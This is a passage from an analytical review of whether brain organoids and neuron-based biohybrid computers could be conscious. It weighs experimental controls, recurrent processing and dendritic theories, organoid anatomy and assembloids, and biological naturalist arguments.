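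The experiment used an open-loop task that did not require the organoids to learn. Liu told Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, that the aim was not to prove organoids could read Braille as people do. She also said the team did not know exactly why three organoids did better than one. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* reported the test without organoids and described the organoids' advantage as limited.

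### Who plays Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character wanders through corridors, fires at enemies and often dies. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs says in the video that the neurons play "a lot like a beginner".

Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system with the company. An ordinary computer runs the game and an encoder, which turns the picture and the distances to nearby objects into stimulation commands. The CL1 stimulates the neurons and sends back spike counts. A decoder on the ordinary computer turns the counts into moves, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the software to earn more reward.

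A code comment in Cole's documentation, quoted by Buntz (2026) in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, made the neurons' role look doubtful: "The CL1 device performs NO computation". The comment describes the program on the CL1, which only relays signals while the learning software runs elsewhere. It leaves open what the neurons do.

Cole's other remark, that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", is more worrying. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so the decoder may learn to play without much help from the neurons. Cole makes this remark in his documentation about an optional, more complex decoder, and suggests that the simulated random spikes used in testing might have caused the problem. For the video he used a simpler decoder, which scores each action only by a weighted sum of the spike counts.

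Cole also provided two ablation modes, which remove the neurons' contribution so that others can test whether it matters. One replaces every spike count with zero, and the other uses random numbers. Cole reports in his documentation that the system learns nothing in either mode, and that real spikes make a noticeable difference. Buntz writes that the game "still plays" under ablation, which is compatible with Cole's report because the game can run even if the player learns nothing.

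The company's account is similar. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the hybrid did better than the learning algorithm alone, which suggested that the cells were contributing. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, calls the result "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". Neither Cole's documentation nor the magazine gives scores or learning curves for these comparisons.

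Even if the reports are right, the ablations can show only that information gets through the neurons, not that the neurons do anything useful with it. With zero spikes, the simple decoder gives every action a score of zero, so the system can't learn. Random numbers contain no information about the game. Both modes would therefore prevent learning even if the tissue only passed signals along, like a wire.

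The encoder is the main alternative explanation for the improvement, because it receives a description of the game and can learn. It could learn when the player should shoot, then send stimulation that reliably produces the spikes for "shoot". Cole's documentation partly addresses this by reporting that reward still improved after he froze the encoder, but the decoder could still have been learning. To credit the neurons with the improvement, someone would have to freeze both programs and publish the results.

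DOOM Neuron, the project's documentation site, calls the neurons "the core policy". The evidence better supports Loeffler's more modest claim in the video that the team has "solved the interface problem". Information can pass into the culture and out again quickly enough to play a fast game.

### A maze without learning software

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, kept the encoder and decoder fixed throughout each trial. Their task was much simpler than Doom. A simulated agent had to find food on a six-by-six grid, guided by an "odour" sensor with three possible readings: food to the left, food ahead, or food to the right or behind. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward.

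The encoder converted the reading to a pulse rate. If the range were 4 to 60 pulses a second, for instance, left would be 4, ahead 32 and right 60. The input electrodes, in the middle of the array, all delivered the same pulses. The decoder compared three regions around the edge, one for each action, and chose the action whose region showed the largest rise in firing above its usual level. The cells then received orderly pulses if the move succeeded and random ones if it failed, much as in DishBrain.

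In this design, the input varies only in its rate, while the output depends on where the neurons fire, so something in the cultured tissue has to convert one into the other. The software cannot gradually take over this conversion, because it does not change.

The team tested 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings, using 26 cultures and more than 4,000 hours of play, and narrowed them to 12 that worked consistently. In the best 1 per cent of cases over five short episodes, the action matched the sensor reading 39 per cent of the time in the first episode and 53 per cent in the fifth. Chance was 33 per cent. Arrays without cells stayed at about 10 per cent or below. When the researchers reassigned the three output regions to different actions and rescored the same recordings, the average improvement disappeared.

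The learning was limited. In the reassignment test, swapping only left and right preserved about two-thirds of the improvement, so the cultures had mostly become better at producing "forward" at the right moments and had learned less about which way to turn.

Zhou and colleagues also weakened the result by selecting these cases for their high scores, since a lucky final episode could raise both the score and the apparent rate of learning. Reassigning the output regions doesn't correct for this, because the recordings had already done well under the original arrangement. However, the team says it reproduced the learning when it applied the best settings to different cultures in later sessions, which luck alone would not explain.

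The cultures also scored 18 to 25 per cent higher than a small artificial neural network when both had only 150 moves to learn from. The artificial networks kept improving with more moves, and a programmer could solve the task with a few fixed rules, such as turning left when the food is to the left. The comparison therefore measures how quickly the two systems learn, not whether neurons navigate better than software.

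Cortical Labs has since used cultured neurons to guide a real robot dog to a target. UA.News' *Robot dog with a chip based on living neurons created in Australia* reports that software converted the cells' activity into movement commands and that feedback signals stimulated the cells. A command such as "turn left" would leave balance and leg movements to the robot's own controller, so the neurons presumably only steered. The controls in Zhou and colleagues' paper apply to the simulated grid, so they don't show how much the neurons contributed to the dog's success.

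### What would credit the tissue?

No single control can separate the neurons' work from everything else in a hybrid. Each one tests a different alternative explanation.

| Control | How it works | Result that would favour the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| No cells | Run the task on an array that holds only nutrient liquid | Performance falls to chance or below |
| Silenced cells | Stop the neurons firing with a drug, leaving the tissue in place | Performance falls to chance or below |
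| Shuffled recordings | Give the decoder real spikes from the wrong moments | The system no longer responds to the task |
| Frozen software | Stop the encoder and decoder from learning | Performance still improves |
| Direct reading | Train the decoder on the stimulation pattern, without the tissue | The version with tissue does better |
| Matched artificial reservoir | Replace the tissue with a non-living system that has similar inputs, outputs and variety of responses | The version with tissue does better |

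Silencing the cells is more informative than removing them, because living tissue can affect how current spreads between electrodes even when its neurons are not firing. Shuffled recordings are better than random numbers because they keep the usual rates and patterns of firing and break only the connection between the spikes and the game.

Freezing the software tests whether the tissue learns, and having the software read the input directly, without the tissue, tests whether the tissue contributes at all. An organoid used as a reservoir could contribute without learning. In the Braille study, three organoids barely improved on direct reading when the data were clean.

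The matched reservoir is the most demanding control and the hardest to set up fairly. A simulated network might do worse than an organoid only because the researchers spent less time adjusting it. If a well-adjusted artificial reservoir did just as well, the tissue would still have contributed, but the task would not have required living cells.

Such a result would not settle whether the tissue was conscious. A calculator can replace a person in adding up a bill, but the person is still conscious. The controls show which part of a hybrid performs a function, and so whether success at a task can count as evidence about the cells. For theories based on how neurons connect or what keeps them alive, the evidence has to come from the tissue itself.

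## Do organoids have the feedback circuits that recurrence theories require?

Recurrent processing theory concerns how neurons connect, so researchers can look for the circuits it requires without giving a culture any task. Almost every dish of neurons has such circuits on the loosest reading of the theory, but nobody has yet shown that an organoid has the circuits required by the reading that best fits the evidence for the theory.

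### What feedback adds to vision

In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme regards the forward sweep of signals through the brain as unconscious. He writes that each level of the visual cortex takes about 10 milliseconds to process a new picture, so within 100 to 150 milliseconds signals have swept through the brain and prepared possible movements. Studies of humans and monkeys indicate that this sweep alone does not produce a reportable experience.

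Lamme uses the term "recurrent processing" for both feedback from later areas to earlier ones and sideways signals between neurons in the same area. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) used brain recordings and hard-to-see pictures to estimate when recurrent processing happens. The effects of recurrence appeared at around 100 milliseconds in early visual cortex, and at around 175 and 300 milliseconds in a later area.

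Several findings suggest that people need this feedback in order to see:

- **Masking.** If a second picture follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, people often do not see the first one. It still sets off a forward sweep, but according to *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, the sweep from the second picture suppresses the feedback.
- **Magnetic pulses.** A pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears can stop a person from seeing it. Pulses to higher visual areas work at earlier times, which suggests to Lamme that the later pulse blocks signals on their way back.
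- **Blindsight.** Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first visual area of the cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess what is there. *The nature of blindsight* gives Lamme's explanation: some signals bypass the damage and travel forward, but the area that would normally receive the feedback is missing.

It is harder to show that feedback is enough. In one experiment Lamme discusses, people watched a stream of letters while textured squares sometimes appeared around it. Half of them later said they had not seen any squares, but their brains had produced feedback in response to the squares, though only among visual areas. Their reports can't show whether they never experienced the squares or experienced them and immediately forgot.

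Lamme therefore gives evidence from the brain the same weight as evidence from behaviour. He points out that masked pictures can activate neurons at the front of the brain without being consciously seen, so activity there does not seem to be enough for conscious sight. Feedback also makes connected neurons fire at the same time, which triggers synaptic plasticity. In his view, feedback therefore has a lasting effect on the brain that a forward sweep lacks. He suggests defining consciousness as recurrent processing, but does not claim that this definition is ultimately correct.

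Others doubt that feedback is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, argues that people may grasp the gist of a scene through forward processing alone, and that feedback occurs in the visual cortex for objects people do not see. *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020) used magnetic pulses and found that conscious perception depended on early activity as well as feedback. The 2020 result is less damaging to recurrence theories, because feedback can't happen without a forward sweep first. But feedback for unseen objects would be a serious problem for the claim that feedback is sufficient.

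### Loops and hierarchies

*A Deeper Look* states the theory in terms that could apply to any system: it is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later to earlier stages of processing. How hard this condition is to meet depends on what counts as a stage. Two neurons that excite each other form a loop, and neurons in a culture connect so freely that almost any culture contains many loops. If a loop were enough, a flat layer of neurons would meet the condition, and so would many electronic devices.

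The evidence for the theory is too narrow to support such a broad claim. It comes mostly from visual systems with a definite order, where early areas respond to small details and later areas to larger combinations of them. Suppose an early neuron responds to a short edge. At first, it fires the same way whether the edge belongs to an object or the background, but feedback can then change its firing depending on the rest of the scene.

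Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, thinks this kind of organisation is what matters. He finds that the brain can extract features and even categorise objects unconsciously, while grouping details together and separating figures from backgrounds go with conscious vision. An organoid that met the theory's condition in this stricter sense would need:

1. input from a sense organ or a substitute for one
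2. an early stage that responds to details, and a later stage that responds to combinations of them
3. connections from the later stage back to the early one
4. evidence that the returning signals change the early stage's response according to the input as a whole

A hybrid's closed loop does not meet these conditions by itself. In DishBrain, the culture's activity moved the paddle, and the culture then received stimulation that encoded the ball's new position. This feedback passed through the environment, much as a person gets a new view by turning their head. Lamme's theory concerns feedback within the system that processes the view.

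Engineers could instead record from one organoid and use the signals to stimulate an earlier one. It isn't clear whether this electronic connection would count as the feedback that recurrence theories require. It could make neurons in both organoids fire together, but there would be no synapse between them to strengthen. Lamme's argument from plasticity would therefore apply only to connections inside each organoid.

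### Could a small circuit have a simple experience?

Theories of consciousness differ over how much of the brain an experience involves. On a global theory, such as global neuronal workspace theory, activity in sensory areas becomes conscious only when it engages a wider network. On a local theory, such as recurrent processing theory, activity within the sensory areas can be enough.

*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone* (2026) divides perception into a forward sweep, feedback within the sensory system, and a later stage that typically involves frontal, parietal and cingulate areas. Local theorists think experience can begin with the feedback, while global theorists think it requires the later stage.

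A local theory is much more favourable to organoids because it does not require frontal lobes, attention or any ability to report. If it is right, a small circuit might have a very simple experience, such as a patch of brightness, without being able to think about it or remember it. Some researchers have gone further and proposed that a single visual area can produce its own "microconsciousness", with one area producing awareness of colour and another awareness of motion. According to *Behavior in Oblivion* (2012), this idea had lost much of its appeal over the previous decade.

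However, "local" refers to where in the brain an experience arises, not to whether that area could support the experience alone. The people in Lamme's examples had living bodies and mostly intact brains. Their visual areas received signals from the eyes, and the brainstem kept the cortex awake. No experiment has shown that a visual area removed from the brain and kept alive in a dish would still support experience.

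The circuits may also be large. Separating a figure from its background may require signals to travel about 20 millimetres across the human visual cortex, several times the width of a typical organoid. A mouse can see with a much smaller cortex, so this distance is not an absolute minimum. But a mouse's visual areas are organised and connected to its eyes, which matters more here than their size.

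### What organoids do without any input

Neurons in an organoid begin to fire without any stimulation. Kenneth Kosik, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, looks for pairs in which one neuron fires within 5 milliseconds of the other, about the time a signal takes to cross a synapse. He explains in Live Science's *'We can't answer these questions'* that these pairs link into a network even though the organoid has never received information from outside.

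In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) describes one set of units that fires in a fairly fixed pattern during bursts of activity, and another set that varies much more. He suggests that the fixed set provides a framework before the organoid has any experience, and that the variable set could form new associations with it once experience becomes available.

These patterns are good evidence that the neurons influence one another, and so of recurrence in the loose sense, but not of a sensory hierarchy. Even if one neuron reliably fires before another, the two aren't successive stages of sensory processing when there is no input to process.

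The best-known comparison with a human brain is a 2019 study by Trujillo and colleagues. Lavazza (2021), in *‘Consciousnessoids’*, reports that the Trujillo team's cortical organoids developed regular oscillations at frequencies also found in a living human brain. The team trained a program on how features of the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, change with age in preterm infants of 24 to 38 weeks. The program could then predict an organoid's age from its activity. By ten months, the organoids' activity resembled some of the infants' patterns.

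Lavazza takes this to mean that the program found no significant difference between the organoids and the infants, but the program could predict age even if the two differed significantly. A program that learned to judge children's ages from their height could also rank saplings by age. The result shows that some features of the activity develop in a similar direction in organoids and infants, but not how similar the underlying circuits are.

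The two recordings also differ in scale, since an EEG combines signals from large areas of cortex, while the electrodes under an organoid record from a tiny patch of tissue. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons can produce oscillations together within a small area, and Lavazza notes that the organoids' oscillations depended on both kinds of signalling. So we can't tell from the oscillations whether a later stage was sending feedback to an earlier one.

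Even a perfect match between brain activity in organoids and preterm infants would not settle whether organoids are conscious. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, some researchers do not think that brain activity in preterm infants is complex enough to count as conscious.

### Older tissue with missing layers

Organoids can now live much longer than when Trujillo's group did its work. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that Paola Arlotta of Harvard University and her colleagues kept organoids alive for five years, compared with the previous record of 694 days. The team grew 34 organoids and checked every six months which genes their cells were using. The cells' biological age closely followed the time they had spent in the lab, and Arlotta said the organoids had continued to develop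 and mature.

The study weakens the claim that organoids always stall at an early stage of development. But it is mainly evidence about how mature the cells are, and mature cells can still have the wrong connections.

Kosik objects to giving an organoid a single developmental age because different parts of development follow different timetables. Two results in Lavazza's review illustrate how much an organoid's "age" depends on what researchers measure. After two and a half months, gene activity in one type of cortical organoid resembled that of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks. The comparison with preterm EEG used organoids that had grown for ten months.

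Organoid anatomy is further behind, especially in the layers where the theory's feedback circuits should be. The human cortex has six layers, and the upper ones grew particularly large during human evolution. Kosik says that organoids do not reproduce the developmental process behind this growth. The new cells would normally settle in layers 2 and 3, which contain intricate local circuits. Kosik also suggests that expectations from later areas may meet incoming signals in the upper and middle layers, and describes this arrangement as poorly defined in organoids.

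Organoids lack blood vessels, which keeps them small and makes this harder to fix. Most also lack microglia, immune cells that help shape connections as the brain grows. But Lavazza describes how one group modified some of an organoid's cells to form a network resembling blood vessels, which helped the organoid mature further. Other groups have added microglia or produced more distinct layers.

These improvements do not guarantee normal wiring. Discover's *brain organoids are farther from consciousness than you might think* describes an earlier study in which scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, compared organoids with samples of developing human brains. They found that the organoids developed abnormally and thought them unlikely to form the complex circuits of a real brain.

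### Joining regions together

An organoid of the cortex alone has no thalamus, the structure deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. It therefore can't form connections between the cortex and thalamus, however long it lives. Assembloids can supply the missing region.

Annie Kathuria's blueberry-sized assembloid combined a brainstem organoid with organoids of other regions. She described it to Undark as a rudimentary model of a fetal brain. The assembloid shows that several regions can survive and connect in one piece of tissue, but adding regions does not by itself create a series of sensory stages with feedback between them.

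Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford has built something closer to such a series. In 2025 it joined four organoids, modeling sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, to reproduce the pathway that carries pain signals. When the researchers applied an irritating chemical to the sensory neurons, activity spread to the other organoids.

This meets the first condition above and part of the second, since the assembloid has a sensory input and several regions in the right order. But it models the route towards the cortex. On Lamme's account, activity that only travels forward is unconscious, so a signal reaching the cortical organoid is not yet a reason to think the assembloid feels pain. In a real brain, the cortex also sends fibres back to the thalamus. Researchers would need to show that the assembloid has working connections of this kind and that they change how the earlier parts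 respond.

Pașca's group had previously built a chain running the other way, from cortex to spinal cord to muscle, and made the muscle contract. Other researchers have grown organoids with simple eye-like structures that respond to different intensities of light. Researchers have therefore separately built the parts for a basic visual pathway.

The three connected organoids at the University of Tokyo come closer to two-way communication, because their activity became synchronised. But the learning experiment measured only what reached the third organoid, so it does not show whether the third organoid changed how the other two responded.

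Researchers could test for feedback directly by stimulating the first stage of an assembloid with several patterns and recording both its immediate response and any later one. They could then repeat the test while silencing a later stage with light, which works in neurons with added light-sensitive proteins. If the first stage's later response disappeared, feedback had probably caused it. If that response had also depended on how the parts of the pattern fitted together, the assembloid would have something like the feedback Lamme describes.

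### Human organoids in rat brains

An organoid transplanted into an animal's brain can receive connections that it would lack in a dish. In 2022 Revah and colleagues, also in Pașca's laboratory, transplanted human cortical organoids into the part of newborn rats' cortex that processes touch. Kosik reports that the human neurons received input from the rats' thalamus and from other parts of their cortex, and responded when the rats' senses were stimulated. The researchers could make the rats seek a reward by activating the human neurons with light.

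The human cells had therefore become part of a working sensory system and could affect the animal's behaviour. They probably took part in feedback too, since they received signals from other cortical areas. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to meeting the strict version of the theory's condition.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an organoid could be conscious on its own. A rat is probably conscious without any human cells, and its brain supplied the sensory pathway and the later stages. If the human neurons contributed to an experience, it was most likely the rat's. The experiment does show that cells from an organoid can join an organised circuit when a brain provides one, so the main obstacle may be the arrangement of the tissue rather than a defect in the cells.

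### Feedback inside a single neuron

Dendritic integration theory, developed by Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki, Matthew Larkum and others, has a more specific requirement about large pyramidal neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex. Branches near the cell body mainly receive signals travelling forward, while a long branch receives feedback near the surface of the cortex. If both kinds of signal arrive together, the neuron can fire a strong burst. According to the theory, conscious processing depends on the two ends of the cell being able to influence each other, which requires input from the thalamus. Suzuki and Larkum found that anaesthetics disrupt this link in mice.

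An organoid would need mature layer 5 neurons, feedback that reached their upper branches, and the right thalamic input. Organoids produce deep-layer neurons, and Lavazza cites work that found some mature features in their branches. But Kosik describes organoid cells' maturation as stunted, and without properly formed upper layers, the upper branches have no normal place to receive feedback.

Joining a thalamic organoid to a cortical one would help supply the input, but researchers would still have to show that the signals reached the right part of each cell and linked its two ends. The neurons transplanted into rats are better candidates because they had thalamic input and grew larger and more mature than similar neurons in a dish. Nobody has shown that an organoid outside an animal meets the theory's conditions.

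### Is it too early to dismiss organoid consciousness?

Kosik concludes that organoids do not meet the conditions of current theories, with the possible but doubtful exception of integrated information theory. He rules out consciousness in organoids with present or near-future technology, but accepts that organoid research may eventually produce it.

Besides the missing anatomy, Kosik stresses that an organoid has never had a body. A fetal brain receives blood from a beating heart and signals from the gut, and the fetus moves against its surroundings. An organoid has no such history and cannot act on the world, so he thinks it has nothing to be aware of.

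In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply to Kosik and other sceptics that nobody knows exactly what consciousness requires, that organoids already have the beginnings of relevant networks, and that technical limits on their growth are probably temporary. Heart organoids start to beat once they are mature enough, and Wood and colleagues ask why brain organoids should develop many of the brain's functions but never consciousness. They think the sceptics should have to prove that consciousness will not emerge.

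The comparison with the heart is limited because heart muscle can beat when neighbouring cells pass signals to one another, even without the structure of a whole heart. Recurrent processing in the strict sense requires separate stages with the right connections between them. Human brain cells have genes that help to build those stages, but in an organoid they develop without the rest of the brain and body that surround them in a fetus.

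Wood and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting their argument to assembloids and to unguided organoids, which develop several kinds of brain tissue. Unguided organoids seem to fit the idea of natural development best, because the method for growing them interferes least. But Kosik told Live Science that although they contain a wider range of cells, their anatomy is even less accurate than that of assembloids.

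Their point about timing has a similar weakness. They note that gene activity in organoids can match that of a fetus at up to 24 weeks, and that connections between the thalamus and cortex form in the fetus at 24 to 28 weeks, which makes organoids seem close to that stage. But a cortical organoid has no thalamus, even if its gene activity matches, so only tissue with both regions could form these connections.

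A better reply to the argument about bodies is that people have experiences in dreams, when little comes in from the senses, and can feel pain in a limb they have lost. An experience therefore need not depend on current input from the outside world or from the body part in question. But dreamers and amputees have years of bodily experience behind them, so these examples don't show that a brain could develop experiences without ever having had a body. Recurrent processing theory doesn't explicitly require a body, but a sensory hierarchy may need input to develop.

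Wood and colleagues also say sceptics are inconsistent to present organoids as faithful models of the brain while denying that organoids could be conscious. But a model can be accurate in some respects and not others. An organoid may be good enough for studying how a virus kills developing neurons even if its visual circuits would never work.

The two papers disagree less about today's organoids than their titles suggest. Wood and colleagues admit that even mature networks could be "empty houses" with no experience inside, and they mainly object to confident predictions. They are right that present limits do not justify saying that organoids will never be conscious. Kosik has the better case about current organoids. Uncertainty about what consciousness requires is a reason to keep checking new systems, but it isn't evidence that a particular system has the circuits a theory describes.

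### What organoids have now

| System | Sensory input | Ordered stages | Feedback that reorganises early responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single organoid | Electrodes, or light if it has eye-like tissue | Not shown | Loops between neurons, but no demonstrated feedback between stages |
| Pain-pathway assembloid | Sensory neurons | Regions in order, from sensory neurons to cortex | Not shown |
| Organoid in a rat's brain | The rat's senses | Yes, mostly in the rat's own brain | Plausible, but the circuit includes the rat's brain |

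Organoids easily meet the loose version of the condition, but so does almost any culture, so meeting it gives little reason to single them out as candidates for consciousness. No organoid or assembloid outside an animal is known to meet the strict version.

Assembloids offer the most plausible way to change that. A visual assembloid might join eye-like tissue to a thalamic organoid and then to two cortical organoids, with connections in both directions. To make the two cortical organoids an earlier and a later stage, researchers would have to arrange the connections so that one received the sensory signals first and the other combined them. The Tokyo experiment gives some reason for optimism, because its organoids took on different roles when the layout was right.

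Nothing known about the cells rules out such a system, and it might not need to be very large. If it worked, a supporter of recurrent processing theory would have good reason to take seriously the possibility that it had a simple visual experience. A supporter of a global theory would still say that it was not conscious.

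## Is living neural tissue enough for the theories that require biology?

A neural culture is alive, but it may still lack what biological naturalists think consciousness needs. The claim that consciousness requires biology can mean at least four things:

- A conscious system needs the right material: neurons, with their chemistry and electric fields.
- It needs cells that maintain themselves through metabolism.
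- It needs to be an organism that regulates its own body and has something at stake.
- It needs an evolutionary or developmental history.

Many biological naturalists make more than one of these demands, and a culture in an incubator does much better on some than on others.

### Is it enough to be made of neurons?

The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term "biological naturalism", held that conscious states are higher-level properties of neural activity. He argued that a program could copy the form of these processes without having their causal powers. Seth makes a similar point with weather forecasting, in which a computer can simulate rain without anything inside it getting wet.

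Neurons in a dish have causal powers. They pump ions, release neurotransmitters and make other cells fire. But Searle's view does not imply that every collection of neurons is conscious. A brain under deep anaesthesia has the same neurons it had an hour earlier, yet the patient normally feels nothing. Consciousness must therefore depend on something the neurons do together, and Searle left it to neuroscientists to find out what.

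The philosopher Rosa Cao gives more specific chemical examples. One that Seth discusses is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses freely through cell membranes. Artificial neurons would have to detect it at an impractical number of places, a problem living neurons avoid because the gas passes into them. Seth adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain, but the cells that produce them are mostly in the midbrain and brainstem. An organoid of the cortex alone therefore has the right kind of cells but lacks much of the chemistry that normally surrounds them.

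Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, puts more weight on the large-scale dynamics of brains, such as the electrical rhythms that spread across them and influence individual cells. Organoids also produce oscillations, but only across a few millimetres of tissue. If the scale and organisation of the rhythms matter, neurons in a dish are not enough, even though each one works normally.

### A biological way of computing

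Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have tried to say what is special about how living tissue computes. They call their view biological computationalism. They argue that functionalists neglect physical dynamics, and that biological naturalists often fail to explain what makes biological computation distinctive. Shavit, in *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*, describes their view as an alternative to both positions.

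Milinkovic and Aru attribute three properties to biological computation. It is hybrid, because continuous changes, such as a drifting voltage, and discrete events, such as a spike, affect each other. It is also "scale-inseparable", because ion channels, whole cells and brain rhythms interact so closely that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Finally, the energy supply constrains the whole process. Engineers design ordinary computers to avoid such interdependence, so that programmers can ignore individual transistors. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Milinkovic and Aru do not restrict consciousness to carbon-based life, and a non-biological system could qualify if it computed in the same way.

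Cultured neurons plausibly have all three features, at least up to the scale of a small network. The encoder and decoder of a typical hybrid lack them because they run on digital computers, so this view gives a reason to treat the tissue, but not the whole device, as a candidate for consciousness. A culture may not cover enough scales, since the range Milinkovic and Aru describe extends to whole-brain activity. Shavit reports that coordination across scales is stronger when people are awake than when they are under anaesthesia. Researchers could look for a similar difference in organoids.

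*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru do not fully establish why these features should be part of consciousness itself rather than just part of how biology happens to produce it. A beating heart also combines continuous voltages with discrete electrical events, links ion channels to the rhythm of a whole organ and depends on metabolism, but few people think it is conscious. The three features could still be necessary for consciousness, but having them is weak evidence that a culture is conscious.

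Seth discusses the related idea of "mortal computation", which is computation that cannot be separated from the hardware that performs it. A trained culture seems to qualify, because no two cultures grow the same connections and nobody can copy what one has learned into another. Some analogue chips would qualify too. Seth knows of no theory of consciousness that uses mortal computation.

### Consciousness as a hologram

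One recent theory is unusually favourable to engineered tissue. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll's *Naturalizing perceptual experience* (2026) proposes that a perception is literally a hologram that forms at the membranes of neurons in the cortex. Mint's *Understanding consciousness* (2026), a column based on interviews with the pair, reports that they rule out consciousness in large language models but think people could one day create it outside a living body.

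Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll's argument starts from electrical noise. A spinal reflex circuit responds reliably to a strong signal, but cortical neurons can be so close to firing that the random leak of a few ions determines whether they fire. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll treat each ion as a wave of possible positions and momenta. They claim that these waves interfere at the membrane, much as light waves do when they record an ordinary hologram. On their account, a system needs both sensitivity to this noise and a membrane that can act as the recording surface.

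On this account, language models fail because they process information deterministically in silicon. Kirkeby-Hinrup told Mint that engineers might "bioprint" suitable surfaces from polymers like those in the ion channels of cortical neurons. The paper also allows for "biological or engineered" systems and says a system of any size could be conscious if it had the right properties.

A cortical organoid has human cortical neurons. If they stay near their firing threshold, as the theory requires, and the organoid receives sensory information to encode, the theory seems to imply that it could already be conscious.

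The evidence for the theory is thin, however. It requires the quantum states of ions to last for about 0.4 milliseconds. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll cite recent calculations that allow this, and they use criteria from the physicist Max Tegmark. But Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states in the brain would last at most about a ten-trillionth of a second, which is roughly four billion times too short. The theory makes testable predictions, such as that changing the balance of cholesterol and polyunsaturated fats in neuronal membranes should change how rich a person's experience is. Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll acknowledge that there is no evidence for this so far.

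Other physical theories also require more than neurons. Johnjoe McFadden holds that the brain's electromagnetic field is the physical basis of conscious states. Any firing neuron produces a field, but his theory requires one that integrates information and influences the neurons in turn. Nobody has shown this in an organoid. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff link consciousness to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Skin cells also have microtubules, so the theory depends on coordinated quantum states that last long enough to have an effect. Seth accepts that quantum effects may have a role in processes such as anaesthesia, but points out that this could be an incidental feature of biological consciousness.

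### Do the cells maintain themselves?

A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer produces outputs but does not produce its own chips. The philosopher Evan Thompson sees a deep continuity between life and mind. In his view, self-production gives even a simple organism a limited point of view, because some things in its surroundings help it to continue and others threaten it.

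Seth uses self-maintenance to question whether a neuron's signals can be separated from the cell that produces them. He cites work by Chintaluri and Vogels that suggests some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, some of the spikes a decoder counts to move a paddle may be part of how the cells maintain themselves.

Cultured neurons maintain themselves in this sense. They depend on an incubator for warmth and on pumps or people to change the liquid around them, but neurons in a body also depend on outside help, from the bloodstream. The source of the nutrients doesn't matter as long as the cells use them to repair and rebuild themselves.

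Cultured skin cells pass the same test. Some theorists accept that consciousness is therefore very widespread. Nick Lane, a biochemist, suggests that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane could be a basis for feeling, and Arthur Reber's "cellular basis of consciousness" extends experience to single cells. On such views, a dish of a million neurons might contain a million tiny subjects and no larger one, and brain tissue would not be special. Seth does not go this far. He allows that something can be alive without being conscious, just as there can be wind without a storm.

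It is harder to say whether an organoid maintains itself as a whole. It organises its own structure as it grows, but it has no skin or circulation, so it is closer to a piece of an organism than to a complete one.

Another question is how the tissue's self-maintenance relates to the task. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses Nasuto and Bishop's argument that building neurons into a computer does not automatically give its activity meaning. On their view, a device that merely uses the tissue as a physical medium lacks the self-maintaining dynamics that make neural activity significant in an organism.

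This is a good criticism of DishBrain and similar hybrids. The neurons kept themselves alive, but playing Pong did not help them do so. Missing the ball did not reduce their food supply, and they would have been fed in the same way if the software had moved the paddle at random.

### Does the culture have anything at stake?

Seth's argument for biological naturalism mostly concerns whole organisms. He thinks the brain perceives the world by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the errors. It does the same for signals from inside the body, but mainly to control the body, so a prediction can act as a target. When someone stands up, for instance, their blood pressure has to rise briefly, and the body adjusts before anything goes wrong.

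Seth connects this kind of control with emotion and mood. Visual experience presents objects in space because visual predictions are mostly about what is there, while feelings are good or bad because bodily predictions are about how well the body is doing. He suggests that a formless feeling of being alive may lie beneath all other experience.

A neural culture does not regulate a body. The incubator holds the temperature steady, and equipment or a technician supplies sugar and removes waste. If oxygen falls, the neurons may fire differently, but their firing does not change the supply. Individual cells can die, but the network cannot detect the danger and act on it.

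Dependence on machines cannot be the whole problem, because a hospital patient can be awake while machines do the work of their lungs and kidneys. But the patient's brain still receives signals from the rest of the body and helps control much of it, whereas a culture has no body.

Seth leaves open the possibility that organoids could be conscious. He finds it conceivable that consciousness is a biological property that does not require a body, and he calls organoids "an interesting test case". But he says that if his arguments are right, having a body in an environment is probably very important for consciousness and may be necessary. An isolated organoid would then be a poor candidate, even though it is alive.

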